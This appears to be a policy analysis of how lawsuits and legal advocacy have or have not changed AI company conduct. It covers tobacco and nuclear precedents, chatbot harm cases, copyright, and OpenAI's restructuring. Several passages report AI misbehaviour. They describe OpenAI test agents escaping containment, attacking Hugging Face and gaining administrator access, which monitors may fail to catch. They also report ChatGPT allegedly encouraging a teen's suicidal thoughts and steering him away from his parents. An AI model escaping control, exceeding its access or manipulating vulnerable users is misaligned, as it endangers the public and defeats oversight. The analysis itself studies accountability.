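In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the litigation. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered over several years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. The study's main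 limitation here is that patents measure invention rather than safety. Patients may have been better off without some of those devices.

Liability doesn't always discourage invention. An earlier study by the same two economists found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer devices. A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that companies introduced fewer new products only in the categories where lawsuits occurred, and did not patent less.

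Galasso and Luo see a parallel with AI, where large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones that could go bankrupt after an accident. The parallel suggests that lawsuits might not slow down frontier AI. DuPont and the other suppliers could stop selling to implant makers because those sales were a tiny share of their revenue, and Galasso and Luo found no decline in the suppliers' own polymer patents. A frontier developer might similarly stop serving medical start-ups while continuing to train larger models.

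### Tobacco

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for about four decades they recovered practically nothing. Juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke, and the companies could outspend any individual plaintiff. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and discovery produced millions of pages of internal documents about what the companies knew about addiction and disease.

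In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years; the other four states had already settled. The companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and marketing aimed at children. They also closed their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, put internal documents online, and paid for a foundation that ran anti-smoking advertisements.

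The manufacturers promptly raised prices by 45 cents a pack. Federal surveys found that 36% of high-school students smoked in 1997 and 22% in 2003. States were also raising cigarette taxes and restricting smoking in public places, so the settlement wasn't the only cause of the decline. It worked largely by making cigarettes more expensive and harder to advertise, and it didn't make the cigarettes themselves any less deadly. It also gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival, because the payments they receive depend on how many cigarettes it sells.

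The role of the state attorneys general in the tobacco litigation is the most useful precedent for AI, because they had public money and a claim that avoided the industry's best defence. The tobacco companies' internal documents are also an encouraging precedent, since AI companies' internal safety tests could be just as revealing. However, the states relied on decades of medical bills and epidemiology, and nothing comparable exists for catastrophic AI risk.

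The tobacco suits also took 44 years from the first case to the national settlement, and the product changed very little in that time. AI moves much faster. Wilf-Townsend (2026) points out in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that Anthropic's annualised revenue roughly doubled to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026, while the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI, filed in 2023, was still stuck in disputes over evidence. Wilf-Townsend argues that such delays also affect the outcome, because judges become reluctant to forbid a practice once businesses and investors depend on it.

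### Social media

Some social media litigation has followed the tobacco pattern, with families suing over harm to their children and attorneys general bringing their own cases. In 2026, juries in California and New Mexico returned major verdicts against Meta and Google over harms from their social media products. According to Wilf-Townsend, the cases could influence thousands of similar claims.

Those other claims could matter more than the two verdicts. If each of several thousand plaintiffs has a realistic chance of winning, a company may find it cheaper to redesign the product than to keep defending it. But judges can reduce or overturn a jury's verdict. The tobacco companies, for example, lost to an occasional smoker and got the verdict reversed on appeal. So the verdicts are good evidence that juries will hold technology companies responsible for harm to young users, but weak evidence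 so far that doing so makes the products safer.

Companion chatbots are the closest match in AI, because they also have young users, identifiable victims, and a maker that can change the product for everyone at once. A model that helps someone build a weapon is a weaker match, because there is no long record of individual injuries like the one that led thousands of families to sue.

### Nuclear power

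Nuclear power is a closer match for catastrophic risk, because a single accident could bankrupt the company responsible. In the 1950s American companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited liability, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability at $560 million per accident. Private insurers covered $60 million and the government covered the rest. The cap is now roughly $16 billion, nearly all of it funded by the industry. Each operator must insure its own plant, and after a large accident all of them would pay into a shared pool.

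Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, regards this system as a success and wants a version of it for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, which would limit litigation, and the developer's liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own assets. Insurance would be compulsory, as Weil also proposes, partly because Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risk.

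Insurers also have reason to prevent accidents. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the operators. Members of the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections. The institute once got a company's chief executive removed by telling the board and the federal regulator about warnings the company had ignored.

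Ramakrishnan's example shows how compulsory insurance could lead a developer to choose a safer regime. The developer preferred the basic safety regime because it could lose no more than its own assets. If it had to insure against the full $200 billion of harm, at a premium equal to the expected harm, it would bear the whole cost to society and choose the comprehensive regime. With a cap of $16 billion, about the size of the nuclear cap, it would choose the advanced regime, which would cost it $130 million, compared with $216 million for the comprehensive regime.

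This works only if the insurer can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Nuclear engineers can work out how a failed pump or valve might lead to a meltdown, and they inspect plants that stay much the same for decades. No one can yet trace failures this way in a frontier model, which its developer may replace within months. Trout argues that insurers would pay for the missing research because they could not set prices from past accidents.

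The nuclear record also offers limited reassurance about catastrophes. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, so the system has never had to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Federal regulators license and inspect every reactor too, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety is due to liability and insurance.

A court could not set up such a system for AI, because only legislators can cap liability for a whole industry and make insurance compulsory. Lawsuits could still help bring it about. In the 1950s, reactor builders wanted protection from liability badly enough to accept compulsory insurance in exchange, and AI developers who feared ruinous damages might accept a similar bargain.

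## What have lawsuits against AI companies changed so far?

OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill suggests that at least one developer takes the threat of liability for a disaster seriously. But American courts have spent very little time on AI disasters or near misses. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched the US government's archive of federal court opinions for those with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They found 727 opinions up to April 2026 and discarded 168 because AI was not central to the dispute. They developed categories by reading samples, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort most of the rest. When they checked 50 opinions by hand, its classifications closely matched their own.

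| Subject of the opinion | Number |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in the legal process itself | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The largest group of opinions has little to do with AI companies, since most of them concern a lawyer or litigant who filed a document written with AI. Of the 342 opinions outside this group, about 40% are about intellectual property and 11% about harmful conduct. Even that 11% includes cases about a railway that relied on AI to monitor its tracks and Uber's failure to act when its software flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault. Only 44 of the 342 involve generative AI.

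Yu and Hutson found no litigation about "safety and certification", one of the policy problems on their initial list. They also compared the court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. About 26% of the incidents concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. They attribute this to negligence law, which usually requires actual harm, so a near miss is unlikely to reach court.

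The study covers only federal court disputes that produced a written opinion. It therefore leaves out many of the suits over chatbot deaths, which are in state courts, and may miss cases that settle early. Counting opinions also can't show whether a company changed anything, so the rest of the evidence has to come from individual cases.

In those cases, a product change that came after a lawsuit wasn't necessarily caused by it. The lawsuit deserves more credit if a judge or a settlement required the change, and less if regulators, legislators and journalists were demanding the same thing.

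### Character.AI and its young users

Two nonprofits, Tech Justice Law and the Center for Humane Technology, worked on Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI alongside the Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm that takes cases for a contingency fee. Garcia's lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defective product. They said the company had designed it to draw children into intimate conversations and had failed to warn parents of the danger.

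In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, and kept Google in the case.

A win for the company on free speech could have discouraged other suits. But the ruling was one trial judge's preliminary decision, which no other court has to follow. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

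The company changed its product in several steps:

- **October 2024.** On the day Garcia's suit became public, Character.AI announced new safeguards for minors.
- **December 2024.** Days after families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls.
- **October 2025.** It announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November.

The last step is the most significant, and the hardest to attribute. No court had ordered it, and California's new law on companion chatbots did not require it. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons. In September the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it and six other companies about their chatbots' effects on children. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

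The lawsuit contributed to these pressures, however. Garcia had testified to the Senate in September, and her case was one of the main reasons journalists and legislators knew about the problem. Without the suit, Character.AI might well still have restricted minors, but probably later. The outright ban also went further than most remedies people were demanding at the time.

Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI later announced its bankruptcy, in October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), states that the service will keep running and that the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18.

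It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. Chatbots are expensive to run, larger companies offer free ones, and Character.AI's founders had left for Google in 2024. But the bankruptcy illustrates why damages are a weak remedy against a company with few assets. Anyone with an unpaid claim must now compete with other creditors, while the chatbots continue to operate under a new owner.

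### ChatGPT and the Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The private firm Edelson and Tech Justice Law represented them. Like Garcia, they relied on product liability and negligence. They said ChatGPT had encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and talked him out of confiding in his parents. The case is pending.

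OpenAI responded in a blog post on the day of the suit. It acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said that parental controls were coming. It gave a timetable a week later and released the controls at the end of September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

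The timing strongly suggests that the lawsuit at least made OpenAI act sooner, but officials were also pressing the company. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had recently spoken to Altman about children's safety and had found the company responsive. Bonta had unusual influence at the time because California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which Elon Musk was also fighting in court. But Bonta's talks with Altman also covered the Raine suit, so some of the official pressure came from the case itself.

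In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Meta made these changes without facing a suit like the Raines', which suggests that bad publicity and political pressure can have effects similar to a lawsuit's. But lawsuits may also have influenced Meta, which was already defending suits over its social media products and could see what was happening to OpenAI.

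Many more plaintiffs have sued since. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) counts dozens of private suits against OpenAI, as well as one by the Canadian province of British Columbia. In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue. Its attorney general accused OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed their own suit in state court. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

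The eight states suing OpenAI have good reason to expect results. They sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). However, 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and a group of eight has less bargaining power.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger protections and parental controls, in August 2026. By then the company had faced a year of lawsuits, news coverage and new legislation, so the effect of any one case is almost impossible to isolate. When the eight states sued, OpenAI cited its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users in its defence. A developer that expects to make this argument to a jury has a reason to build such features first, which is how deterrence should work. But it also has a reason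 to choose features that look good in court, even if others would protect users better.

Nearly all of these cases concern harm to users. The eight states also allege that ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings, whose victims may never have used it. A ruling on those claims would be more relevant to catastrophic misuse than one about a user's suicide, because it would address whether a developer is liable for harm its users do to other people.

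### Anthropic and the pirated books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* led to by far the largest payment of any of these cases, although the plaintiffs lost on the question that mattered most to the industry. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed the class action in August 2024, accusing Anthropic of copying their books without permission to train its Claude models. Private law firms represented them on contingency, so the case needed no money from AI safety donors.

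In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled that scanning printed books the company had bought was also fair use. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them in a permanent library, and he ruled that fair use did not excuse that.

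The narrow ruling still left Anthropic facing potential damages of $360 million to $72 billion, because US copyright law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work and the class covered roughly 480,000 books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

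The suit almost certainly caused the payment and the destruction of the files, because the settlement required both. It is less clear whether it changed how Anthropic obtained books. The company had hired a former head of Google's book-scanning partnerships in February 2024, six months before the authors sued, and had begun buying printed books in bulk. Evidence in the case showed that it had already become less keen to train on the pirated copies "for legal reasons". Other developers were already facing several copyright suits, so the general threat of litigation may have changed Anthropic's behaviour before this suit did.

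The settlement had very little effect on safety because it gave developers a strong reason to pay for their books but no reason to test their models more carefully. Anthropic could also afford the $1.5 billion. It had just raised $13 billion from investors, and the settlement was less than a month's revenue at its early 2026 rate. Copyright suits could slow AI down because developers must now spend money on data, but Alsup's ruling also removed some of the legal doubt about training itself.

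### xAI and California's transparency law

In *xAI v. Bonta*, the AI company is the plaintiff, challenging California's training-data law, which has applied since January 2026. The attorney general's lawyers are defending the law with public money.

The law requires developers to disclose very little. *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), by the anti-surveillance group S.T.O.P., explains that the summary of training data need only be "high-level", and that a developer does not have to release the data, its algorithms or its source code. The group adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

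The legal dispute is about how strictly judges should review such requirements. In their amicus brief, LASST and its allies compare the summary to an ingredient label. They want the court to apply the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under that test, a state can require factual, uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak. If the appeals court agreed and applied a stricter test, California would need a much stronger justification for the law.

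The state's defence has kept the law in force, and xAI's published summary is a modest but real result. A donor can't credit LASST's brief with this, because the state's own lawyers had already won in the trial court, where the judge refused to block the law, before LASST filed the brief. The brief could still influence the reasoning of the appeals court, which had not ruled when LASST filed in July 2026. To credit the brief with that, a donor would need to find signs of it in the opinion, such as an argument that the judges adopted from LASST and that the state had not made.

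### California's suit over escaped AI agents

One of the newest cases bears most directly on loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the press release announcing the suit, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Attorney General Bonta's suit, detailed in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Agents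 also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interfered with the public's safety or comfort. The second, under California's Unfair Competition Law, includes the charge that OpenAI deceived people about its precautions. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring. If he succeeds, states might be able to enforce voluntary safety promises.

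The nuisance claim is more ambitious. It avoids the difficulty that Yu and Hutson describe, because a state can ask a court to stop a danger to the public without finding an injured plaintiff. Local governments in California have used the theory successfully, suing makers of lead paint in 2000 and obtaining a $305 million settlement in 2019. But Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. That objection may carry less weight here because OpenAI's tests were not sales. No court has yet decided whether careless testing of an AI model can be a public nuisance.

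*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, ten million such customers would mean $25 billion for each entity, though a judge could impose less.

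A court order could matter more than any money OpenAI has to pay. A judge could order the company to follow its own monitoring policy, which would be much easier to enforce than a general instruction to be safe. This might still not prevent another escape, because a company could monitor its agents as ordered and fail to notice what they were doing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that evaluation groups such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

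OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last point and says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

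The suit can't have caused those improvements, because all of them came before it. It also can't explain OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, which Headwaters Wire dates from 25 September to 1 October. California's investigation might have contributed, because it was announced about two months before the suit, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. But the attack had embarrassed OpenAI, and other states were demanding answers too. They warned in a joint letter that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

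There has been little news of the case since. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### How much credit the lawsuits deserve

The grades below are judgments about attribution, and a strong grade doesn't mean that the change was large or useful.

| Case | Main change | Credit due to the suit | Kind of harm |
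|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | $1.5 billion payment and destruction of pirated files | Strong | Financial harm to authors |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Safeguards for minors, then an end to open-ended chat for them | Moderate | Consumer harm |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Parental controls in ChatGPT | Moderate, mainly for speed | Consumer harm |
| Later ChatGPT suits | ChatGPT for Teens | Weak | Mostly consumer harm |
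| *xAI v. Bonta* | None; the transparency law remains in force | Strong for the state's defence, none yet for LASST's brief | Consumer information; catastrophic risk only indirectly |
| *California v. OpenAI* | None yet | None yet; weak for the earlier investigation | Catastrophic risk |

The copyright suit against Anthropic gets the strongest grade for changing a company's conduct, but it is the least relevant to catastrophic risk. Copyright law gave the authors a fixed range of damages for each book, so Anthropic could estimate what losing might cost. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a case in which an AI agent escapes and does limited damage. Only California's suit directly addresses the danger of losing control of AI systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

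That case is too new to count as a failure. The best evidence of success would be an order or settlement that made OpenAI monitor its tests in ways its competitors did not. If every major developer adopted the same safeguards at about the same time, it would be much harder to tell whether they were responding to the lawsuit, to the attack on Hugging Face or to incidents of their own.

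## Did legal pressure change OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI's restructuring is a better test of cheap legal advocacy than any of those cases. A few small nonprofits objected to a specific plan, OpenAI dropped part of it, and two states published the terms they had accepted. The dispute was also directly relevant to catastrophic risk because it was about who controls a frontier developer. But much more powerful people were also pushing OpenAI in the same direction.

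### The plan and the first objections

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with the nonprofit's board in charge and a cap on what investors could earn. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* dates the first reports of a plan to end the nonprofit's control to September 2024. Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, the business would become a public benefit corporation controlled by its own board, while the nonprofit would own shares and support projects in health care, education and science. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, and those who did invest made their money conditional on changing it.

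Elon Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, was already suing. His federal case, filed in August 2024, accused Sam Altman and a colleague of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. Musk, who by then owned the rival company xAI, also asked for a preliminary injunction to block the restructuring.

A judge considering such a request has to weigh the public interest, so outsiders could make arguments about it. In December 2024 Encode filed an amicus brief, which LASST helped write. Encode (2024) argued that OpenAI would stop putting humanity's interests first and start balancing them against those of investors, and that no amount of money could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. Encode also relied on a promise in OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building artificial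 general intelligence (AGI) and help it instead.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but refused the injunction. She indicated, though, that Musk's central claim, that the restructuring would betray the nonprofit's purpose, might have merit. In April, she rejected a brief from a group of former OpenAI employees because she found it unhelpful.

### Letters to two attorneys general

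LASST and Encode then formed a coalition with other campaigners called Not for Private Gain. On 17 April 2025, the coalition wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring and question OpenAI's board. Its main legal argument was that the two officials could hold OpenAI to its mission as long as the nonprofit ran the business, because they could enforce the nonprofit's duties on the public's behalf. Once a public benefit corporation was in charge, the letter argued, only shareholders, who would mostly want higher profits, could sue the directors. The signatories also asked why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in May 2023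 had become obstacles by September 2024.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

The coalition was not satisfied, and Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2025) explains how the nonprofit could keep its votes and still lose its influence. A controlling shareholder chooses the directors but does not run the company, and the directors of a public benefit corporation must by default balance its mission against profit. If the nonprofit fired directors for favouring investors, their replacements would have the same legal duties and might make the same choice. The coalition therefore wanted the corporation's founding document to put the mission first. It also asked for either the power to fire directors and executives or some other way to enforce the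 mission.

### What the states obtained

In late October 2025, Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to a revised plan. The table compares its main terms with those of the old structure and the original proposal.

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | Corporation's own board | Corporation's board, whose members the nonprofit appoints and can remove |
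| Directors' duty | Mission before profit | Balance mission and profit | Mission alone on safety and security; balance on everything else |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
| Attorneys general's reach | The whole business, through the nonprofit | A nonprofit without control | The nonprofit, plus advance notice and regular meetings |

The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the corporation's mission or control. The office can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense, and either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. LASST and its allies have no right to do so because they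 are not parties to the agreement.

Most of these terms look like improvements only when compared with the December 2024 plan. The safety committee, for example, had received its powers in September 2024, so the states preserved an existing safeguard. Compared with the old structure, the public lost the profit caps and some of the nonprofit's authority. OpenAI also gave Microsoft access to its models until 2032, including any that qualify as AGI. The previous contract would have ended that access once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI.

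In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), an interview recorded a week after the deal, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the end of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI was a "poignant loss" for the public. But he considered the concessions a significant win compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" that OpenAI had first proposed.

### Musk's defeat

Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, after the restructuring was complete. On 18 May a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022.

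The jury never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal he would have expected to win on that question. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date of the harm was a factual question and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

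The verdict left the October terms intact and set no precedent on what a charity's directors owe the public. But it shows that plaintiffs who wait for the clearest evidence that a company has abandoned its mission may miss the deadline to sue, because a mission usually erodes over several years.

### Who deserves the credit

LASST tells donors that its work on the coalition "helped convince OpenAI to back off its original restructuring proposal". That is probably true, but its contribution could have been anything from decisive to very small.

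The attorneys general had the most leverage. Delaware law makes Jennings the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and California law makes Bonta responsible for supervising charitable assets held in the state. OpenAI therefore had good reason to want their agreement before it restructured. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates the start of Jennings's review to 9 October 2024, more than two months before Encode's brief and six months before the coalition's first letter. It adds that she had aimed to preserve nonprofit control from the beginning, and that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Jennings has as much reason as LASST to claim credit for the change, but the date of her review is hard to dispute.

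The "civic leaders" OpenAI mentioned may not have been LASST's coalition either. On 9 April, a separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Both appeals came within four weeks of the reversal, so their timing is not evidence for one over the other. Fortune (2025) lists regulators, safety advocates and competitors among the plan's critics, and some former OpenAI staff had also criticised it publicly.

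Musk gave OpenAI two further reasons to reconsider. The judge's remarks in March meant that the restructuring might go before a jury, which a company raising billions of dollars would want to avoid. Musk had also tried to buy OpenAI. The coalition's second letter cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help fend off a hostile bid. OpenAI was therefore considering a form of nonprofit control two months before the coalition's first letter, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

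Musk's involvement was also a liability for the campaigners. In its reply to the April petition, OpenAI told Bonta that the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors who would gain from its downfall. Encode's brief was more open to this criticism than the letters to the attorneys general, because it supported Musk's request for an injunction, while the letters did not ask anyone to rule in his favour.

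LASST more plausibly influenced the details of the final terms than the reversal itself. In May 2025 it was unclear whether the nonprofit would be able to fire the corporation's directors. The coalition asked for the nonprofit to have that power, and the October terms include it. The coalition also wanted the corporation's founding document to put the mission first, and the final version does, but only on safety and security issues. However, Jennings had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, who may well have noticed the same weaknesses in Delaware law on their own.

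OpenAI's board minutes and emails from April and May 2025 could show which threats the directors took seriously. The attorneys general's drafts would be even more useful. If Jennings had already demanded full nonprofit control in March, the coalition's first letter deserves almost no credit for the reversal. If the rule about safety decisions first appeared in a draft after 15 May, in wording close to the coalition's, the second letter deserves quite a lot of credit for that rule. Interviews with the lawyers who negotiated for the two states could also help if someone conducts them before memories fade.

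Without such evidence, it seems most plausible that the attorneys general's power was necessary, that Musk's suit made them harder for OpenAI to resist, and that the coalition improved the terms somewhat. The coalition may also have made it harder for the two officials to accept weaker terms, since 30 well-known people had publicly told them what to look for.

### How much control the nonprofit has in practice

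The nonprofit's formal control matters little if it doesn't use it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. When the deal closed, the nonprofit and the corporation had the same directors except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and may not sit on the corporation's board. The states required a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but that still leaves most of the nonprofit's directors supervising themselves.

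OpenAI's history supports the sceptics. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive, as it was entitled to do, but he returned within days after nearly all of the staff sided with him. Nothing in the October terms would stop employees and investors from resisting the same way again. The nonprofit's board can also choose to give up the special shares that secure its control.

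Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial is some evidence on the other side. He said that the safety committee had formally requested a delay of models twice, and had asked for more information or data at other times. Not for Private Gain (2026) treats this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. The testimony is also one of the more useful results of Musk's failed lawsuit, because the public might not otherwise have learned of the delays. However, the committee did not prevent the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026, and Bonta's suit over the escape does not rely on his powers over charities.

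### Why there is no reliable ratio

The campaign's cost-effectiveness can't be calculated because there are no figures for its benefits or its cost. LASST's fundraising page describes the campaign but gives no budget for it, and the only total listed is $490 from a supporter's fundraiser. A full accounting would include staff time at Encode and the other groups, as well as unpaid work by professors and former employees. A brief and two letters must have cost far less than Musk's trial, but the total could be $100,000 or $1 million.

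The full value of the nonprofit's stake in the new corporation overstates the benefit of legal pressure, because the nonprofit would have received shares under the original plan too. It also gave up something in exchange, since the old structure entitled it to all profits above the cap. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion, which would be a return of 130,000 to one on a hypothetical cost of $1 million. Transformer cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company instead of about 26%, so on his view it lost value in the restructuring.

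Legal pressure may have done some good by changing how the nonprofit spends its money. The nonprofit has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to reduce the risks from AI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that this year's spending will address threats such as AI-assisted biological attacks. The coalition had complained that the original list of health care, education and science did not serve OpenAI's actual purpose. Nobody has shown that this complaint changed the spending, but if it moved even 1% of the $25 billion toward AI risks, it was worth $250 million to the field.

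Nonprofit control is even harder to value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the campaign cost between $200,000 and $1 million and had a 1% to 20% chance of being the reason the nonprofit kept control. Suppose also that this control lowers the chance of a catastrophe by between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The campaign would then be 10,000 times as cost-effective under the most favorable guesses as under the least favorable. Even this range leaves out the possibility that Bonta and Jennings would have insisted on the same terms anyway, in which case the campaign achieved nothing.

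## What does a lawsuit cost, how long does it take, and who pays?

Prices for individual pieces of legal work are easier to find than the cost of a whole campaign, such as the one over OpenAI's restructuring. Each figure in the table covers only one side's costs.

| Legal work | Cost | Whose cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amicus brief | Nothing to $100,000, often $40,000 or more | The group that files it |
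| Suit that a judge dismissed twice at an early stage | More than $1 million | The defendant, OpenAI, by its own account |
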